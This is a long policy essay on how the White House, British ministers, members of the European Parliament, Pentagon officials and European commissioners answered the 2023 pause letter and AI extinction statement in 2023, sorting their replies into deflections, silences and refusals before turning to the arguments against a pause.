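# How governments answered the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction statement

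## The two texts and the governments they reached

In spring 2023 two non-profit organisations published appeals about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In March the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of their most powerful models for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some of the field's best-known scientists signed both. The White House, the British government, the European Commission and members of the European Parliament reacted over the following months.

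Agreeing with the letter would have required far more of a government than agreeing with the statement. Halting a training run means stopping a company from spending its own money on its main product, while a government can call a risk a priority without stopping anything. The exact wording of each text therefore matters when judging the official answers.

### The pause letter

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March and became public on 28 March. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause "for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Developers train a model by running huge quantities of data through it, on thousands of specialised chips and often for months. A training pause stops them from building new models above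 some level of capability, but models already in use keep running.

The pause had to be public and verifiable, and it had to include "all key actors" so that no laboratory would have to stop while its rivals continued. The letter included no method of verification. Three weeks later, the institute proposed in a policy paper that governments monitor computing power at data centres and that chips carry firmware that could alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. Neither system existed in April 2023, so a pause then would have depended largely on trusting the companies.

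The pause letter stated that if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". Here a moratorium is a stop that governments impose, while a pause is something laboratories do themselves, so an official could reject a moratorium without objecting to a voluntary pause. The signatories did not define "quickly", name a government or suggest a legal instrument. Journalists often blurred the two words. Fortune (2023), for example, described the whole appeal as a call for a six-month moratorium.

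During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Systems that followed the protocols were to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) conceded that the wider governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer" than six months. By 12 April, the institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) was describing a pause that would last until the protocols were in place. Six months was therefore a minimum, and a government that took the request literally could not have known when the pause would end.

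The proposed pause was narrower than much of the coverage suggested. The Future of Life Institute said in its FAQ that the pause would not affect AI research in general or any system already on the market, and that it concerned "a very small pool of actors". This narrow scope also drew criticism. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of language models, found it ironic that the signatories wanted to stop models stronger than GPT-4 but said so little about GPT-4 itself.

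Margaret Mitchell, who once oversaw ethical AI research at Google, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what would count as "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute's answer was to use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. According to the FAQ, most researchers regarded compute as a good proxy for how powerful a model is, so a pause could apply to all training runs above some threshold. The policy paper added that officials can measure compute more easily than talent, data or algorithms, and that only a few companies supply the chips.

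The institute gave no number, however, and it would have struggled to give one. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used for GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute relied on an outside estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch, which put GPT-4 at about eight times the compute of the next closest model, Google's Minerva, and about seventy times that of GPT-3. Only OpenAI knew exactly where the proposed line lay. (Lawmakers later wrote compute thresholds with actual figures into their rules.)

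It is also unclear how much a pause would have disrupted OpenAI's plans. An early version of the letter described GPT-5 as already in training. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, denied this in April and said that OpenAI would not start training it for some time. If that was true, the leading laboratory could have observed much of a six-month pause without changing its plans.

Alongside the pause, the signatories wanted AI developers to work with policymakers on measures that would outlast it:

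- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking and similar tools, to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- a system of auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical research on AI safety
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

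In the April paper, the institute turned most of this list into recommendations to governments that applied whether or not the laboratories stopped, so a government could refuse the pause and still do much of what the institute asked for. It wanted companies to complete a risk assessment before getting access to large amounts of computing power, and to be certified by independent auditors before deploying high-risk systems. It also wanted developers of general-purpose systems to be strictly liable for harm, meaning liable even without proof of negligence.

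### Who wrote and signed the letter

The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. According to the FAQ, the other signatories first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign. They included Elon Musk, whose name led most of the headlines. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that Musk had no role in the drafting, although the Musk Foundation is a major donor to the institute. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*, reported that Musk said in June he had not thought anyone would agree to the pause.

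Other prominent signatories included Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the physicist John Hopfield and several researchers at Google's DeepMind laboratory. Nobody from OpenAI signed, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. The chief executives of DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign either, so the letter lacked the signatures of the people who could have carried out its main request.

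Some early signatures were forged. Someone shared the letter on social media before its press embargo ended, and pranksters added names through the open form. Vice found that people had impersonated Altman, Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. In *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, the institute confirmed to Gorrell that the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates were fake and that it had removed them and tightened its checks. Altman's name then reappeared, and the rapper Ja Rule's appeared near the top of the list. The institute stopped displaying new names until its vetting caught up.

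The early signature totals for the pause letter are hard to compare. On 31 March Reuters counted more than 1,800, while Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, gave over 30,000 on the same day. The institute's own copy of the letter from 5 May has 27,565. The largest early figure probably included names that nobody had yet checked. The count on the institute's website had reached 31,810 by August 2026. Forged signatures embarrassed the organisers but do not cast doubt on the leading names, which the institute says it verified directly.

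Real signatories had reservations too. Emad Mostaque, head of the AI company Stability AI, wrote that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. Four researchers whose work the institute had cited in support of the letter, including Mitchell, publicly objected to it, mainly because they thought it distracted from harms AI was already causing. Dan Hendrycks, another cited researcher, stood by the letter. He directed the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement two months later.

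### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is one sentence long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree on one than on a long letter.

In a short preamble, the organisers wrote that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The organisers wanted to "open up discussion" and to let each expert know how many others shared the worry. In a forum post that day, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they hoped to move the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can hold in public without seeming eccentric. These aims concern what people feel able to say, so an official could serve them just by repeating the sentence.

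The statement's brevity helped it attract signatories. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who headed three leading laboratories, signed alongside Bengio and Russell. Geoffrey Hinton, the most cited computer scientist along with Bengio, headed the list. Other signatories included professors from Chinese universities, executives from Microsoft and Google, former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and US congressman Ted Lieu. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta had not signed. The center's staff confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which prevented the false signatures that had appeared on the March letter.

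The extinction statement contains no remedy, threshold or deadline, and it names nobody who ought to act. Hendrycks went a little further in the press release, calling for "global action" and for the level of effort that countries had put into preventing nuclear war, but he proposed no particular law, treaty or institution. Altman could sign the statement in May without changing how OpenAI trained its models, and a government could likewise agree with it without changing its policies.

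I would not call the sentence empty, though.

Anyone who endorses the extinction statement accepts that extinction from AI is a real possibility and belongs in the same class as nuclear war, and critics can later hold an official to that. In *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023), published the same day as the statement, the Future of Life Institute complained that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", and turned to the world's governments.

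### Who could answer, and what they already had in hand

The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all had AI policies under way in March 2023. The policies dealt mainly with how people use AI systems, and none gave an official the power to stop a training run.

The United States had the most direct reach, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies. A president can instruct federal agencies by executive order and can invite company heads to make promises, but broad new duties on private firms ordinarily need an act of Congress. President Joe Biden's main text on the subject was the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which dates from October 2022. It consists of five principles:

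- safe and effective systems
- protection from algorithmic discrimination
- data privacy
- notice and explanation
- a human alternative to automated decisions

The Blueprint states that it is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". Under its first principle, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wanted testing to include "the possibility of not deploying the system". This is the closest the document comes to the pause letter, but it applies to releasing a finished system and does not cover training. The framework for managing AI risk that the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued in January 2023 was also voluntary. The government did have one binding control on computing power. Since October 2022, exporters had needed licences to send certain advanced chips to certain countries, but those rules did not limit training inside the United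 States.

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had a majority in the House of Commons, so his government could expect to pass an AI law if it wanted one, but it had just decided against it. Its white paper (a formal statement of policy plans), *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), came out on 29 March, one day after the letter became public, which was too soon for a considered reply. "Initially, we do not intend to introduce new legislation", wrote Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary. Existing regulators would apply five principles without legal force, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the chance to contest a decision. The government planned no new AI regulator, though it expected to place a legal duty on the existing ones later if the voluntary approach fell short.

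The white paper's premise also conflicted with the letter's. Ministers chose to regulate the use of AI "rather than the technology itself", arguing that a chatbot summarising an article poses different risks from the same chatbot giving medical advice. The institute wanted controls at the training stage, before anyone knows how a model will be used. Inside Privacy's *UK Government Adopts a Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation* records that ministers had nonetheless shown interest in the underlying models by promising an expert taskforce on foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. They made that promise in the Spring Budget, before the letter, so the letter cannot have prompted it.

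The European Union was the only one of the three with a broad AI law in progress. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had put forward the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, could amend it and had to agree on a final text. In March 2023 Parliament was still settling its position. Under the draft, providers of "high-risk" systems would have to show that the systems met set standards before putting them on the market, in some cases through an independent assessor. How far the law should cover general-purpose models was still in dispute. Akhil pointed readers to a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory on technology firms' lobbying to keep such models out of the law.

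Neither the European Commission nor a group of members of the European Parliament could order a laboratory to stop. But the members were already considering a bill, and they could amend it to include some of the letter's policy requests. The White House and Downing Street had no such bill.

### Timeline, March to November 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 15 March | The British government promises a foundation-model taskforce in the Spring Budget |
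| 22 March | Date on the pause letter |
| 28 March | The pause letter becomes public |
| 29 March | The British government publishes its AI white paper |
| 12 April | The Future of Life Institute publishes its policy recommendations |
| 17 April | Members of the European Parliament call for a world summit on AI |
| 4 May | AI company heads meet Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House |
| 24 May | AI company heads meet Rishi Sunak in Downing Street |
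| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 7 June | The British government announces an AI safety summit |
| 14 June | The European Parliament adopts its position on the AI Act |
| 21 July | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| 13 September | Commission President Ursula von der Leyen gives her State of the Union speech |
| 22 September | Six months since the date on the pause letter |
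| 26 October | Sunak gives a speech on the risks of AI |
| 30 October | Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park |
| 2 November | The British government launches its AI Safety Institute |

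## Official answers to the call for a pause

Reporters and legislators began asking governments about the pause letter within two days of its release. A few officials said explicitly that development should not pause. Others neither accepted nor refused a pause and pointed to work already under way. Some left a question about a pause unanswered or talked about AI without mentioning one. One group of European legislators agreed with the concern in the letter but not with the pause it proposed.

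No government ordered a training pause, but some of these answers were deflections rather than refusals. An official who refused took a position on a pause, usually for reasons that others can check, while one who deflected may have held almost any view, or none. The speaker's authority also matters, because several of the firmest statements came from people with no say over what AI laboratories train.

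### The White House

The letter came up near the end of the White House press briefing on 30 March. Peter Doocy of Fox News told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that a thousand of the world's smartest people saw profound risks in AI. He did not mention a pause but asked about regulation: "They want you guys to regulate it. Will you?"

In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Jean-Pierre said the letter raised challenges that the administration had already addressed in its non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. She added that "a comprehensive process" was under way to give the federal government a cohesive approach to AI's risks and opportunities. She did not explain who ran the process or when it would finish, and she had nothing to announce. She deflected even Doocy's question, since she did not say whether the administration would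 regulate AI.

Doocy's follow-up did mention a pause, but a longer one than the letter proposed. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Fox News explained that Yudkowsky had just argued in an op-ed that a six-month pause understated the seriousness of the situation, and that a moratorium on large new models should be "indefinite and worldwide". Doocy read out his warning that without one, "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this "does not sound good".

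The room laughed, and Jean-Pierre laughed too and remarked on Doocy's delivery. Doocy pressed her, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She said the White House had seen the letter and understood its signatories' concerns, and again referred to the comprehensive process. He then asked whether Biden worried that AI could become self-aware. She used the phrase "comprehensive process" five times before thanking him "for the drama" and moving on.

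The transcript gives little support for reading the laughter as the administration's verdict on the pause letter. People laughed at Doocy's deadpan question and again when he repeated the line about everyone dying. That prediction and the demand for an indefinite stop came from Yudkowsky rather than the letter. Nobody in the room asked Jean-Pierre whether Biden supported a six-month pause on training, so she never had to say yes or no.

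When Fox News asked again afterwards, Jean-Pierre referred its reporters to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security and foreign policy. The council indicated that it would respond quickly, but more than 24 hours later it had not commented on the call for a moratorium. This silence is weak evidence of anything, since it was a missed reply to one news outlet.

On 4 April Biden was due to discuss AI with his science advisers, and shares in AI companies had fallen that day. At the White House briefing before the meeting, a reporter asked whether the companies had anything to fear from it. This time Jean-Pierre brought up the moratorium herself. "I know there were questions about enforcing a moratorium," she said, and added that there was nothing to announce. The word "enforcing" suggests that she meant a pause imposed by the government, which the letter's signatories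 wanted only if the laboratories failed to act.

Jean-Pierre's answer that she had "nothing to announce" was not a refusal, but it is weak evidence that anyone was considering a pause. Press secretaries use the phrase on many subjects, and she had given nearly the same answer about the baseball game.

Biden spoke an hour and a half after that briefing began. In *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers on Science* (2023), he mentioned neither the letter nor a pause. He said AI could help with disease and climate change but that the country had to address risks to society, the economy and national security. Most of his specific requests concerned social media. He asked Congress to pass a privacy law that would limit the data companies collect, ban advertising targeted at children and make companies put health and safety first.

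Biden came closest to the letter's subject when he said that technology companies have a responsibility "to make sure their products are safe before making them ...". A company could meet that standard while training a model of any size, provided it tested the model before selling access, whereas the signatories wanted to pause the training itself. As the remarks ended, a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous. "It remains to be seen," Biden replied. "It could be." He did not say whether training should be paused.

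### Two refusals from the Pentagon

A month later, two American officials from another part of the government plainly rejected a pause. On 3 May John Sherman, the Defense Department's chief information officer, told a conference in Baltimore that some people had argued for a six-month pause, "which I personally don't advocate towards". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023) quotes him as adding that adversaries overseas would not stop. The wording differs slightly in Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* (2023), but both versions include "personally", marking the remark as his own opinion.

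Craig Martell, the department's chief digital and AI officer, also opposed a pause in a separate talk that day. He argued that the United States would have lost its leadership if it had stopped six months earlier, and added, "I mean that strongly." Martell said generative AI left him "scared to death". He feared that people would trust fluent systems too much when nobody had built in safeguards or could validate the output. He distinguished this from the fears of Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton, which he compared to the plot of the *Terminator* films. The danger Martell described came from models already on the market, so he could be alarmed about AI and still see no use in a pause.

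Three weeks later, Sherman dropped the qualifier. *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (Demarest, 2023) reports that, in a speech in St. Louis on 24 May, he recalled that some had advocated "taking a knee for six months" and answered, "No. Not at the Department of Defense, not the intelligence community."

No American official in these months rejected a pause more bluntly than Sherman, but he was partly refusing something nobody had asked of him. The pause letter concerned only the few laboratories able to train systems more powerful than GPT-4, and most of the Pentagon's AI work was of another kind. Demarest cites a federal watchdog's count of at least 685 AI projects there in early 2021, several of them tied to major weapons systems, and lists navigation, targeting and logistics among the military's intended uses. A cap on the largest language models would presumably not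 have affected most of this work. Sherman also argued against a pause in the private sector, which the letter did request.

Neither man regulated AI companies or spoke for the president. Their remarks show that a senior official could publicly reject a pause outright in May 2023, and that the White House press secretary had chosen not to in April.

Members of Congress could speak even more freely. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota and a leader of the Senate's AI caucus, objected to the letter at a hearing in April because he thought pausing was the greater risk, TechTarget reported. His view mattered in the Senate, but he belonged to the opposition party and did not speak for the administration.

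### The British replies

On 30 March a British member of Parliament asked whether the technology secretary would respond to the pause letter. Paul Scully, a junior minister in the department, replied in writing on 17 April. Scully (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, first praised British-based companies such as DeepMind, then gave three reasons to discount the letter: people had questioned "the veracity of some of the signatures", some researchers whose work it cited had apparently raised concerns, and it was "not expressly targeted towards the UK or any other government".

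The first two points were true but did little to settle whether a pause was a good idea. A forged signature has no bearing on that question. The cited researchers' complaint was mainly about harms that AI was already causing. Scully mentioned the complaint without addressing it, which would have required him to explain what Britain was doing about those harms.

His third point depends heavily on the word "expressly". The signatories named no government, but they called for a government moratorium as a fallback. When Scully answered on 17 April, nearly three weeks after the letter, no leading laboratory had agreed to stop. The institute had also published a paper of policy recommendations for governments five days earlier. By then it was difficult to maintain that the matter was between the institute and the companies.

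Scully then claimed that British policy already met the letter's requests. He described the government's planned central risk function as "aligned with the calls to action in FLI's letter". This team would draw on industry, regulators, academia and civil society to monitor future AI risks. He also wrote that Britain's work on technical standards and AI assurance (ways of checking that a system is trustworthy) was "in line with efforts to develop shared safety protocols".

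There is something in this. The signatories did want more oversight and outside expertise, and a monitoring team would supply some of both. But the standards hub that Scully cited had opened in October 2022 and the assurance plan dated from December 2021, so neither was a response to the letter. The protocols that the signatories wanted were also much stricter, because laboratories would have had to meet them before building anything more powerful. Scully passed over the requests that would have cost the government or the companies most:

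- a regulator dedicated to AI, which the white paper of 29 March had ruled out for the time being
- tracking of large pools of computing power
- legal liability for harm
- the pause itself

Scully also wrote that the new Foundation Model Taskforce would "strengthen UK capability" in the technology, an aim that fits poorly with the rest of his answer. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, heard about the taskforce ten days later during *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe's AI policy?*, a discussion hosted by the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. He welcomed the attention and the money but said that safety requirements should apply equally to a British government project and to private companies.

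On 30 March 2023, a member of the House of Lords asked how ministers intended to use the United Nations Security Council, where Britain has a permanent seat, to seek a six-month halt to advanced AI development. The Foreign Office's reply appears in the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The department wrote that AI would create new challenges, that Britain would need to adapt its regulation, and that it favoured "a collaborative approach, including with our international partners". It did not mention the Security Council or give a view on a pause.

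Both replies went out on 17 April, and they share several phrases almost word for word, including that the letter was not "expressly targeted". The two departments had evidently coordinated their answers, and both carefully avoided saying whether the British government thought a pause was good, bad or impossible.

A similar exchange had taken place in Paris on 5 April, when Hervé Saulignac, a Socialist deputy and critic of the government, asked the digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, about AI strategy and then revealed that ChatGPT had written the question. In his follow-up, Saulignac, who wanted faster regulation, called the pause "absolutely illusory" because private groups had no interest in slowing down, and demanded that France press other democracies to build a regulator. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle*, Barrot replied that Europe would soon have a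 law sorting AI uses into forbidden, conditional and permitted ones. He did not address the pause.

### Twelve members of the European Parliament

Also on 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament published an open letter, the fullest answer to the pause letter from any group of politicians. These members had the most influence over the AI Act in Parliament. Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei were its co-rapporteurs, the members who lead Parliament's work on a bill. Eight others were shadow rapporteurs, who follow the bill for their party groups, and two had drafted opinions on it for other committees. The twelve came from five party groups, ranging from the Greens to the conservative ECR.

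The members wrote that they had taken note of the call for a six-month moratorium. They shared "some of the concerns" in it but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", which they did not identify. They were "in agreement with the letter's core message", which they took to be that the rapid evolution of powerful AI called for "significant political attention".

The twelve agreed with the institute by treating its reason for alarm as the message and leaving out what it wanted done. That is a generous reading of an appeal whose title begins with the word "Pause". Accounts also differ on how strongly they agreed. Reuters (2023) quoted them as seeing a need for "significant political action", but the text of their letter has "attention", which is a much weaker demand.

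The members followed this with five demands:

1. They undertook to write rules for foundation models into the AI Act, so as to steer very powerful AI in a direction that was "human-centric, safe, and trustworthy".
2. They called on Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and President Biden to convene a global summit, which would agree preliminary principles for developing, controlling and deploying such systems.
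3. They asked the heads of the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for EU and US officials, to settle an agenda for the summit at their next meeting, and wanted the European Parliament and the US Congress involved.
4. They asked democratic countries to reflect on systems of governance, oversight and support for very powerful AI, and invited other countries, "including non-democratic ones", to exercise "restraint and responsibility".
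5. They called on companies and laboratories to take more responsibility, work harder on safety, be more open with regulators and keep control of the systems they were building.

Only the first of these was within the members' own power, and only it had a direct legislative result, the foundation-model amendments that Parliament adopted in June. The summit request had a longer and less direct history.

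The letter's only request for restraint is in its fourth demand, which the members addressed to non-democratic countries. They asked democracies to reflect, and companies, nearly all of the leading ones American, to "strive for an ever-increasing sense of responsibility". If very powerful AI is dangerous enough that non-democratic governments should hold back, it is hard to see why a laboratory in San Francisco should get milder advice. The members may have assumed that democracies could rely on law instead, but they did not make that argument.

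The twelve members still went further than the White House or the British ministers in one respect. They described the AI Act as a tool for "specific high-risk use-cases" and said it needed additional rules for developing general-purpose systems as well as deploying them. Biden's standard applied from release, and the British white paper was about use. The members accepted the institute's premise that the law should cover a model before anyone knows how people will use it.

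The joint letter from the twelve signatories does not say that they reject a pause. Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023) had reported on 13 April that Parliament's negotiators on the bill were "rejecting a moratorium on AI development". This is the outlet's summary, not a quotation, and it describes a broader stop than the one the institute wanted. It is still credible, since the negotiators and the signatories must have overlapped heavily. It is also consistent with Tudorache's own comment. Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation, calls summit on emerging tech* quotes him calling the proposal for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist", though also "another signal" that the issue needed serious political attention. The joint letter also mentions alarmism, but attributes it to unnamed statements. Most likely, the negotiators did not want a moratorium and saw no need to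 say so in a letter meant to win support for their bill.

### The European Commission

It is unclear whether a Commission spokesperson replied to the pause letter in March. Commissioners later made two remarks that can look like replies, but only one is about pausing.

On 8 May Margrethe Vestager, a Commission vice-president, told reporters in Berlin that there was "no time to waste" in passing the AI Act, according to AFP's *'No time to waste' on AI law, says EU's Vestager* (2023). The Commission had proposed the law two years earlier, and progress had been slow. Vestager hoped that negotiations between the EU's institutions could start before the summer and finish by the end of the year. Anyone who had signed the pause letter could have agreed with her. AFP's report includes no comment from her on the six-month pause, so her remarks count as silence on it rather than a rejection.

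In a remark that bears indirectly on the letter, Vestager called the draft law "future proof" because it targeted uses of AI and not the technologies behind them. Three weeks earlier, the twelve members of Parliament had concluded that rules for particular uses were no longer enough. The Commission and Parliament's negotiators were both in a hurry, but they disagreed about whether the bill needed to cover powerful models regardless of their use.

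Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, rejected a pause. On 18 June, four days after Parliament had voted on its position, he wrote in *Artificial intelligence* (Breton, 2023) that "now is not the time to press the pause button". He said the challenge was "to act quickly" and to exploit the advances while controlling the risks. He argued that regulation would let development go ahead by giving start-ups the legal certainty they need.

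The statement is a blog post based on an interview with the newspaper Le Parisien. In it, Breton did not mention the pause letter, GPT-4 or a six-month period. The letter was the obvious source of the word "pause" by then, but he rejected a pause in general. The Commission published the text on its website as an official statement, which gives it more weight than the opinion Sherman called personal. Breton's is the only refusal in these months from a politician directly responsible for AI law. It came nearly twelve weeks after the letter, almost halfway through the proposed six months.

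### Italy stops ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority temporarily barred ChatGPT in late March, while other governments were still deciding what to say, over allegations that OpenAI had broken privacy law in gathering data. Fox News described Italy as the first Western country to ban access to such a chatbot outright, and reported that another user might have seen the personal data of 1.2% of paying ChatGPT subscribers. Regulators in France, Spain and Germany also opened investigations, according to AFP and The Next Web's *EU lawmakers fear AI moving too fast, call for global oversight*. OpenAI restored the service in Italy at the end of April.

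Because Italy's ban came within days of the pause letter, people often treated the two as one story. Exertier (2023), in *The Race Against AI*, put them under a single headline on 3 April. The Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity (2023) went further in *Moratoire artificiel*, presenting the ban as a continuation of the movement for a moratorium, though he noted that the Italian authority had based it on possible data protection violations.

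A training pause would have stopped OpenAI from building a more powerful successor to ChatGPT while leaving ChatGPT available, whereas the Italian order blocked ChatGPT in one country and did not restrict training. The Italian authority acted under existing privacy law, for reasons unrelated to the model's capabilities. The letter is also unlikely to have prompted the ban, because it became public on 28 March and the regulator would have had to conceive, investigate and issue the order in about three days.

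The Italian case was partly about training, however, because the privacy regulator also objected to how OpenAI had collected personal data, which developers use to train models before release. A ban on training with any of Europeans' personal data might have slowed a future model considerably, but the Italian authority restricted the service instead.

In spring 2023, an Italian regulator used an existing law to halt the world's best-known AI service within Italy, and OpenAI complied. The episode weakens any suggestion that officials were simply powerless. However, no comparable law existed for training runs, and no Western government body halted the training of a new model.

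### Did governments reject a pause outright?

A common summary of this period is that governments rejected the pause outright. Sorted by what each official said about pausing, the answers look like this:

| Date in 2023 | Who answered | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March | White House press secretary | Deflection |
| Following days | US National Security Council | Silence |
| 4 April | White House press secretary | Deflection |
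| 4 April | President Biden | Silence |
| 13 April | European Parliament's AI Act negotiators | Refusal, as Table.Media reported it |
| 17 April | Paul Scully, British technology minister | Deflection |
| 17 April | British Foreign Office | Deflection |
| 17 April | Twelve members of the European Parliament | Agreement with the concern, another remedy |
| 3 May | John Sherman and Craig Martell, Pentagon | Plain refusal, Sherman's a personal view |
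| 8 May | Margrethe Vestager, European Commission | Silence |
| 24 May | John Sherman, Pentagon | Plain refusal for defence and intelligence |
| 18 June | Thierry Breton, European Commission | Plain refusal, without naming the letter |

The summary is accurate for Breton and the two Pentagon officials, but not for the White House press office or the British ministers, who deliberately avoided giving a verdict. It also oversimplifies the position of the twelve members, who adopted part of the institute's programme without taking up its main request.

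Even the officials who plainly refused were rejecting something broader than the letter proposed. Sherman spoke of stopping, and Breton of a pause button for AI. Tegmark complained in April that people had misread the letter as a demand to "just stop everything", when it covered only the riskiest training. None of the officials who refused addressed the narrower question of whether a handful of companies should pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, though they might have refused that too.

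Nobody can cite the White House's answers of March and April, or the British ones, as a finding that a pause would have been harmful or unworkable, because the officials who gave them made no such finding in public. A supporter of the letter could object that sorting the answers this way makes little practical difference, since a government that talks about its comprehensive process until the requested six months have run out has turned the request down as surely as one that says no in the first week. That seems right to me about the effect, but it doesn't show what the governments thought of a pause.

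The timing is also suggestive. Nearly all of the deflections date from the first three weeks, when the letter was in the headlines and many voters were hearing about the dangers of AI for the first time. The refusals officials made under their own names came in May and June, when it was clear that the laboratories would not pause voluntarily and saying no had become much easier.

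## The reasons given against a pause

Officials who rejected a pause in 2023 usually gave their reasons in a sentence or two. Senators, congressional witnesses, think tanks and academics argued against one at greater length, and American and British politicians still used most of the same arguments in 2026.

The strength of each argument depends on who would pause. One country might stop its own laboratories while others carried on, the leading companies might stop voluntarily, or every country able to train the most powerful models might stop at once, with inspectors checking compliance. The pause letter's signatories wanted a verifiable stop by all the leading laboratories, so an argument that works only against one country acting alone does not apply to their proposal.

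| Argument | One country alone | Leading companies, voluntarily | All countries, verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals would not stop | Strong | Depends how close the rivals are | Does not apply |
| Nobody could verify or enforce it | Weak, since a government can inspect its own companies | Moderate | Strong |
| Faster rules are better | Holds if the rules arrive in time | Holds if the rules arrive in time | Holds if the rules arrive in time |
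| The benefits forgone are large | Grows with the length of the pause | Grows with the length of the pause | Grows with the length of the pause |
| The dangers are speculative | Strong if true | Strong if true | Strong if true |

### Rivals would not stop

Mike Rounds, the Republican senator who objected to the letter in April 2023, told three witnesses in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that he thought the greater risk was pausing while "near-peer competitors leap ahead of us". He asked whether anyone could expect other countries to take a break.

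The witnesses broadly agreed with him. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, said a pause would mean "ceding the advantage to the adversary". Josh Lospinoso, who ran the military cybersecurity firm Shift5, expected the United States to lose its say over ethics and norms as well. Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND and a former White House official, wanted democracies to keep the lead. Sankar and Lospinoso both had a commercial interest in faster military adoption of AI, and Sankar used his opening statement to ask for at least 5% of the budget to go on capabilities that would "terrify our adversaries". That is a reason to check their premises, of which there are four:

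1. China would keep training while American laboratories stood still.
2. It would gain significant ground in that time.
3. Losing ground would harm American security.
4. That harm would be greater than any danger the pause averted.

It is safe to assume that China would keep developing AI if only the United States stopped. But the letter asked everyone to stop, and none of the witnesses gave evidence that China would refuse a joint pause. Sankar said Beijing had told developers that their generative models must display socialist characteristics. He meant this as a warning about Chinese AI, but it also shows that the Chinese government is willing to constrain its own companies for political reasons.

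The Future of Life Institute disputed the second premise, saying that six months "is not long enough for others to 'catch-up'". That was plausible in 2023, given GPT-4's estimated lead in compute, and Matheny himself told Rounds that American export controls on chips could delay China further. But the letter asked for a pause of at least six months, and the institute's reply doesn't address a longer one.

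Matheny also gave the senators a reason to doubt the fourth premise. He worried about AI that could help build cyber weapons and bioweapons, and he thought the threat would most likely come from a rival that stole American models or built its own with American chips. He thought the strongest argument for a pause was that American laboratories needed to "get their cybersecurity together". If he was right, a laboratory that trains a more powerful model before it can protect it from theft may help China keep up.

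### When a joint pause is stable

A simple game theory example shows how much depends on the fourth premise. Countries A and B each choose to pause or race. The numbers are invented, higher is better, and A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | −6, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, −6 | 1, 1 |

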